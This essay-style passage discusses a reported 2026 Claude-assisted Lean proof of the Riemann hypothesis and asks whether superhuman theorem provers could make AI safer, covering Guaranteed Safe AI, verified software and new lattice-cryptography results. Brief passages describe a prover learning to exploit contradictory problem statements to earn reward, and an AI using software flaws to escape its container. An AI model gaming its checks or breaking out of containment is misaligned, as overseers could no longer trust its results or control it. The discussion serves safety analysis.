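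In August 2026 an Anthropic employee told a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with Claude.

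Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Alpöge's announcement, which describes who did what. The proof started from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, the problem of counting the points on a curve. Stepanov's method builds a function with a zero repeated m times at each of the N points. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so N can't exceed D/m, and a large m gives a tight bound. The method doesn't carry over directly to the original hypothesis because it uses derivatives to detect repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no derivatives.

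Alpöge had planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and steered the work toward the right setting for the full version. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The substitute for repeated zeros was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed making the chain as long as the square root of X. For primes up to a trillion, that means about a million lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

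Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that an AI with general intelligence would not have needed guidance. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, could not tell how much Alpöge's success owed to skill in using AI and how much to better models and more computing power. By Alpöge's account, a human chose the strategy, so the proof is poor evidence that Claude can run such a project by itself, but better evidence that it can supply deep ideas once somebody has pointed it in the right direction.

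The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checks ran on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports separate checks with the same verdict. Rubinstein also confirmed a shorter version, which Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to 76,000 lines within five days.

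Mathematicians could be certain of the result well before they understood the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, drafted with three AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen steps that it did not prove outright. A cautious operator would have needed only a checker's yes-or-no verdict, but mathematicians want the ideas, and to get them they have to read what the AI wrote.

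People also have to read the theorem's statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the formal statements clause by clause and finds places where a single inequality sign excludes genuine zeros that would make the claim false. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove cause more trouble in training. If a problem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a prover rewarded for accepted proofs will learn to use the contradiction. This requires no intent to deceive, because the checker tests whether a proof matches the written statement, and training improves the prover's performance on that test.

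### Whether mathematical skill carries over

If Yudkowsky is right about shared patterns, a system that becomes very good at proofs will find other kinds of problem-solving easier. Huan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared how more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning performed on tasks in mathematics, science, coding, planning and following instructions. In most models that had improved at mathematics, the gain did not transfer to other subjects.

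They then tuned one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. The version trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while the version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, did well in other domains too. The second result gives Yudkowsky's side some support, because developers train strong provers with reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-14B had already been trained on a great deal of general text, and the mathematics may have sharpened skills it already had. AlphaGeometry's network would be a better test because it was trained only on geometry.

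The uneven abilities of today's models count against a strong form of the argument. Tao calls AI astounding in some directions and inadequate in others, particularly on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or lack data. Vatter found that models that solve problems people need years of study to approach also make mistakes in basic logic. If one set of patterns accounted for most of a model's ability in every subject, the gap between its best and worst subjects should be smaller.

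In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by calling the hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He wrote that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to suit machines, but that nobody could say this of the Riemann hypothesis. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is well below the 90% used in weapons, but by a process that might be able to reach that level.

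Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't generalize very far beyond abstract domains like math and coding". An AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams does not choose between the two possibilities.

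They conflict less than they seem to. Weddings are hard to score, so an AI that is bad at planning them is consistent with Yudkowsky's new argument. That argument concerns the training method and doesn't depend on skill at proofs carrying over to other tasks. A company can train an AI directly on AI research, because it can test whether a new model scores higher. The argument is weakest on the quality of those tests. Lean can check a proof exactly and quickly, whereas an experiment in AI research can take weeks, and a higher score may not mean a better model. If AI research turns out to be nearly as easy to score as proofs, abilities confined to mathematics and code would be enough for most of what Yudkowsky fears.

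### How the 2021 expectations fared

Ngo guessed that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis before it was dangerous. The proof now exists, and nothing like Bostrom's story happened. This only partly supports Ngo, because a human directed the work and Claude is a general-purpose model. The purely mathematical mind that Ngo imagined is still hypothetical.

Nobody knows how far Yudkowsky's "shallow mind" can improve either, because the field moved on from designs like AlphaProof before they stopped improving. Broad search does seem to explain some recent successes. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports a point Gowers made in August about the best-known results: a counterexample requires only one object that breaks a claim, and the searcher can keep guessing until one turns up. Gowers added that language models can also prove difficult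 statements. The Riemann hypothesis is now the clearest example.

Yudkowsky predicted the speed of progress better than his more cautious colleagues. In late 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. One event at those odds should change an observer's views only modestly. Most forecasters were much less accurate about the Riemann hypothesis. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another problem of that rank by the end of 2026.

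Results from the strongest current models can't settle the disagreement about engineering reasoning between Yudkowsky and Shah. Both made forecasts about models trained on online text without major additions, and the strongest current models were also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which is a major addition.

### What mathematicians still do

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes that AI will be able to do research-level tasks and asks what the goals of mathematical research are. In the slides for *Math 2.0*, Tao answers that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable long-term aims. Tao argues that it was a good proxy while proofs were scarce, but that pursuing it blindly does harm now that they are abundant. Tao adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation.

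In October Tao also drew attention to a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The Academy expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions, providing key ideas, judging whether AI results are reliable, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). It already looks doubtful that people will remain essential for providing key ideas, given Alpöge's account of Claude's contribution three weeks later.

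Gowers is less willing to rank understanding above solving problems. He refused to sign a letter in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, called problem-solving a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. Many mathematicians, himself included, see understanding as a tool for solving problems, and he thinks the field has benefited from having both views. In August he had suggested that one sign of models reaching human level on a much wider class of problems would be proofs whose methods are surprising at first, seem natural in hindsight and are hard to find by accident. The Riemann proof may meet these criteria, but people will have to understand it before they can tell.

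An AI might well be able to do much of what these mathematicians want to keep for people, and the issue is who ought to decide. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. AI has already begun to choose some of its own questions. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), said that Claude's August result showed it doing interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

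However, no checker can score the choice of which question to work on. A company that wanted an AI with good mathematical taste would probably have to train it on mathematicians' judgments, and the AI would then learn what impresses them. Yudkowsky described this problem with human ratings to Shah. A narrow prover avoids it only because someone else picks the theorems.

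## Whether proofs alone could make the world safer

Someone who owned a safe superhuman prover would still have to choose which theorem to prove. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a theorem whose proof would save the world should replace every other line of research, but his example depended on helpful aliens. People who have looked for a real example have found theorems that would be useful, profitable or dangerous to prove, but none whose proof would stop somebody else from building a lethal AI.

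### Looking for a theorem worth proving

In *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (2022), the blogger azsantosk proposes a plan for using a theorem prover to make the world safer. The prover's owners would first use it to earn more than $100 billion in finance, materials science or other fields where formal results are worth money. They would spend the money on an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI projects. By azsantosk's figures, the US National Security Agency costs $10 billion a year and the CIA $15 billion, so the money could fund a comparable agency for years. The agency would use the prover to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown flaws in software. It would then build support for an international ban on dangerous research and help enforce it.

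azsantosk admitted to having spent much less time on the ban, which is the only part that would make the plan a pivotal act. A commenter objected that these were really two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. azsantosk agreed, and added that a very rich backer could start on the second at once, without waiting for a prover. The theorems would therefore contribute money and stolen secrets, while people would have to do the persuading and enforcing.

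The commenter Donald Hobson suggested another candidate in March 2022 in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a public discussion of the dialogues where readers put questions to Yudkowsky, Ngo and others. He imagined a network that only approximates the equations of quantum mechanics. Engineers could drag atoms around on a screen and let an optimizer improve a tiny motor or logic gate. The system would need very little information about people, and its target would be a simple equation. An exact model of this kind would let a prover act as a planner. But another commenter replied that blueprints for nanomachines already exist and that the hard part is assembling them. A third asked how nanotechnology would save anyone, given that it would also produce much faster computers for AI.

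### Stating alignment as a theorem

In the same discussion, a reader asked why the theorem could not be about alignment itself, specifically the problem of making a trained system really adopt the goal it was trained on. The reader proposed a statement of the form "there is an optimizer f with property P", where P might be that f never creates, while running, another optimizer that defeats f's original objective. A suitable proof would provide both f and a guarantee that f has property P. Since the statement involves neither people nor the physical world, the search for the proof should be safe.

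Those who replied said the main difficulty was writing the statement to be proved. One conceded that the proof search might be slightly dangerous too, but said this hardly mattered as long as nobody could write down what to prove.

The longest reply worked through an example. Let A be the set of available actions, and let u be a function that gives each action a score. We want a function f that takes in u and returns the best action. For a finite set of actions, the theorem that a best action always exists takes one line in Lean, because the mathematical library already contains it:

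```
theorem best_action {A : Type} [Finite A] [Nonempty A]
    (u : A → ℝ) : ∃ a, ∀ b, u b ≤ u a :=
  Finite.exists_max u
```

The function f scores every action using u and returns the one with the highest score. If three actions score 2, 5 and 3, f returns the second. The theorem is true and the method is correct, but nobody is any safer, because all the difficulty lies in defining u. To score a real action, someone needs a function W that predicts what the action would lead to and a function V that measures how good that outcome is, so that u(a) = V(W(a)). The theorem holds for every possible u, including those that give the highest score to a disaster.

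A more demanding theorem could require f to find a good enough action with a fixed amount of computing. The reply predicted that somebody else would end the world before a prover found such a function, and that W and V would still be missing even if the prover succeeded. Physicists do not have a complete theory of the universe, and a usable description would have to be much coarser than particle physics anyway. Even with a good description, it would be hard to calculate an action's consequences and judge them. Anyone who could do all this would already have solved most of alignment, and could probably describe the safe system directly instead of asking a prover for it.

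Another reply was about a hypothetical theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. According to that reply, anyone who could state the theorem formally would have done "250% of the work" of aligning the AI.

The reader replied that this asked too much. An optimizer that reliably pursued any goal it was given might well destroy the world while making the strawberries, but even that would be progress, because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. This is a good answer to the strawberry example, since the property P doesn't refer to human values. But someone still has to write P, and the reader admitted not really knowing what "optimization" is.

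One commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion, judged many open problems in AI alignment to be either ill-defined or too hard. Some of them call for a theory of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Such situations cannot exist, so people must decide by philosophical argument which properties the theory should have before there is anything to prove. The commenter thought progress was possible if people could formalize the problems while keeping them relevant to AI. Another participant had just released more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated in eight research areas. A strong prover could quickly solve the well-posed ones, and people would then learn whether the answers matter.

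### Whether AI could do the alignment research

If writing the statement is the hard part, the obvious next step is to have an AI write it. Ngo suggested something close to this when he and Yudkowsky first talked. His candidate for a pivotal act was to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, and he thought it relatively safe because it meant solving intellectual problems instead of achieving outcomes in the world.

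Yudkowsky considered having an AI solve alignment more dangerous than having it design nanomachines. An AI that solves alignment has to think about how to write AI code and may have to model human psychology in great detail, and an AI that understands both has easy access to very harmful strategies. He also rejected the distinction between intellectual problems and outcomes, because every output that people use has effects in the world. He expected any workable first solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects. He saw no significant overlap between solving alignment and producing a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture.

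He put this more strongly two months later, in the emails that Shah and Yudkowsky published. He wrote that AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work" it does, regardless of how it does it. He compared wanting a system weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world to asking for water that isn't wet. Shah's milder wording was that an AI able to help enough to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already. Shah considered this claim a major crux and wished the debate had spent more time on it. He expected gradual progress, which would leave room for systems that help with research before they become lethal.

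Ngo replied that he was not talking only about narrow AI. He argued that individual humans have general intelligence but cannot destroy the world, so there should be a range of general systems that are also too weak to do so. The question for him was how much those systems could do. But he would not promise that people would use even narrow systems safely, since he thought plenty of people would be willing to do things that could destroy the world.

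Yudkowsky suspected that optimists avoid the problem by picturing an AI that hands over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but one that gives a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it is. The criticism is fair to many vague proposals, but optimists can answer it by naming one task and assessing both its power and its danger. "Prove this lemma about a learning algorithm" is a safe task of modest value. "Tell us which definition of alignment to adopt" could be worth far more, but people would have to judge the answer because no proof checker can, which brings back the problem with human ratings. For tasks in between, such as proposing definitions along with theorems that test them, neither side has shown where the danger begins.

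### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most developed plan for using a strong prover is to produce a separate proof for each system that could do serious harm, rather than a single decisive theorem. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that come with proofs of safety. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

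For example, suppose an AI decides how much water to add to a tank each minute. The specification is that the tank must never hold more than 100 liters at the end of a minute, and the world model is that at least 1 liter drains away every minute. A small program called a gatekeeper sits between the AI and the valve. If the tank holds L liters, the gatekeeper lets the AI add x liters only when L + x − 1 is at most 100. The proof is by induction. The tank starts at or below the limit, and if it is within the limit at the end of one minute, the gatekeeper's rule keeps it there at the end of the next. The proof assumes nothing about the AI except that it can reach the valve only through the gatekeeper, so it holds however intelligent or hostile the AI is.

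If a leaf blocks the drain and the tank holds 100 liters, the gatekeeper still allows 1 more, and the level rises to 101. This happens even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model was false.

A superhuman prover supplies most of the verifier. It would find proofs for systems far more complicated than a tank, making it practical to use more realistic world models. It does not supply the world model or the specification, which are the W and V missing from the maximization example. The plan is more promising than that theorem because a specification can be much less ambitious than a full account of what is good, and one like "never above 100 liters" is easy to write.

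Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple was chosen to direct. The program has not produced a general way to guarantee the safety of frontier models. In the 2026 forum discussion, a commenter still recommended the agency's work to mathematicians as research on foundations.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a related hope, which a commenter quoted in the 2022 discussion. As AI approached a dangerous level, developers might stop improving it while the world's best mathematicians, including Tao, analyzed the systems and perhaps proved what their limits were. The pause would come before the proofs, so something other than a proof would have to cause it.

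### Whether the real world can be modeled

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that such plans fail at modeling the world. Proofs are about symbols, and the physical world matches those symbols only approximately. The threats that worry people most are also the hardest to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in a human body and accurate data about that body. Dickson did not expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon, because improving proof search doesn't make measurements more accurate.

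Omohundro replied to such critics in a series of comments in 2024, saying they had the argument backwards. He was claiming that an explicit proof has great advantages where a system really is safe, not that formal methods could guarantee any property people might want. Physical parts will always fail, but engineers can limit how often they fail and how much damage results, and make it harder for an attacker to cause a failure. When the discussion turned to a ship that had lost power, he asked why the backup supply had not let the ship stop, why no emergency anchor had dropped, and why tugboats had not escorted it. Formal models could cover each of these safeguards without describing the whole ocean.

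He went too far when he wrote that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of every safety property that a system actually has. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure satisfying the chosen axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some truths about whole numbers can't be proved from a given set of axioms, and the same is true of some facts about programs that could run forever. If a computer has finite memory, one could in principle avoid this problem by checking every state it can reach, but that might take longer than the universe will last.

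His practical answer, to build systems so that the proofs are easy, is better. If nobody can predict how long a search will take, a programmer can add a time limit and a safe fallback, which gives the whole program a provable time bound. The gatekeeper follows the same principle, because nobody has to prove anything about the large neural network behind it.

This works best for machines with few ways of affecting the world. It works much less well for an AI that talks to people, because a gatekeeper would need a formal rule for which sentences are manipulative. Omohundro acknowledged that the social level is harder. He listed ten ways to misuse self-driving cars, including murder for hire, insurance fraud and blocking roads for ransom, and wanted makers to supply checkable certificates covering software, hardware and road rules together. A proof that a car obeys its steering commands doesn't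 prevent any of these crimes if the criminal gives the commands. The critics are therefore right about guarantees for society as a whole, but many of its parts could be much safer, as the defenders argue.

### Proofs about real software

Software is the best case for formal verification because a program is itself a mathematical object. The traditional obstacle is labor. When researchers verified seL4, a small operating-system core, in 2009, the proof ran to about 200,000 lines for some 8,700 lines of code. It took roughly 20 person-years because people had to work out thousands of details that no programmer had written down. Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle. Formal proofs tend to be only four to ten times as long as the informal arguments behind them, so if a programmer has a sound reason to believe that the code works, an AI should be able to formalize it. But that ratio measures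 the length of a proof, not the work of finding the missing details.

For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg, Shaowei Lin and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked general-purpose models to write a program for each, along with a proof that the program met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically; 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust; and 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test that required only the proofs, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

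These figures predate the models of 2026 and surely understate what AI can do now. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 85 times as long as seL4's proof, although line counts in different proof languages are only roughly comparable. The length of a proof is no longer a convincing reason to leave an important program unverified.

But the benchmark's tasks were mostly small, and each came with its specification. A company would have to write its own specifications, and an omission in one does as much harm as a bug in the code. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order". The missing requirement, that the output must contain the same items as the input, is easy to spot, but omissions are much harder to spot in the specification for a payment system or for a program that supervises other AIs.

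Verified software could still reduce the danger from AI without requiring the AI to be aligned. If the software that contains an AI is proven to lack a certain flaw, the AI cannot use that flaw to break out. This would make it harder for an AI to escape or take over other computers, and would give people more time. It would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI and choosing to release it.

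### The cryptography results of 2026

Cryptography is the most direct example of how a proof can affect the world. Much of it depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. In 2024, Omohundro called this a weak spot in any program of provable safety and mentioned continuing worry about the new American standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The main standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is very hard.

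On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, with proofs checked in Lean, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. As a rough illustration, for a problem of size 1,024, a method that needs 2 to the power of 1,024 steps will never be practical, while a typical quasi-polynomial method might need 2 to the power of 100. That number is far smaller but still enormous, and later improvements could reduce it.

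A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards. They expect the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to the new systems.

The labs have been more careful with findings about encryption already in use. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

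The hazard in these results comes from what the proofs contain, not from Claude's agency, although Claude is a general-purpose model. A proof that an algorithm breaks a cipher normally contains the algorithm, so it would be just as useful to a thief if a prover that knew only mathematics had written it. Confining the prover would not help once people released the proof. Even if an operator published only the checker's verdict, attackers would learn that a break exists and is worth looking for.

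azsantosk's plan of 2022 had counted such attacks as an asset for the people trying to prevent a catastrophe. The companies that now hold some are treating them mainly as something to keep from spreading. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that this can work for long. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs.
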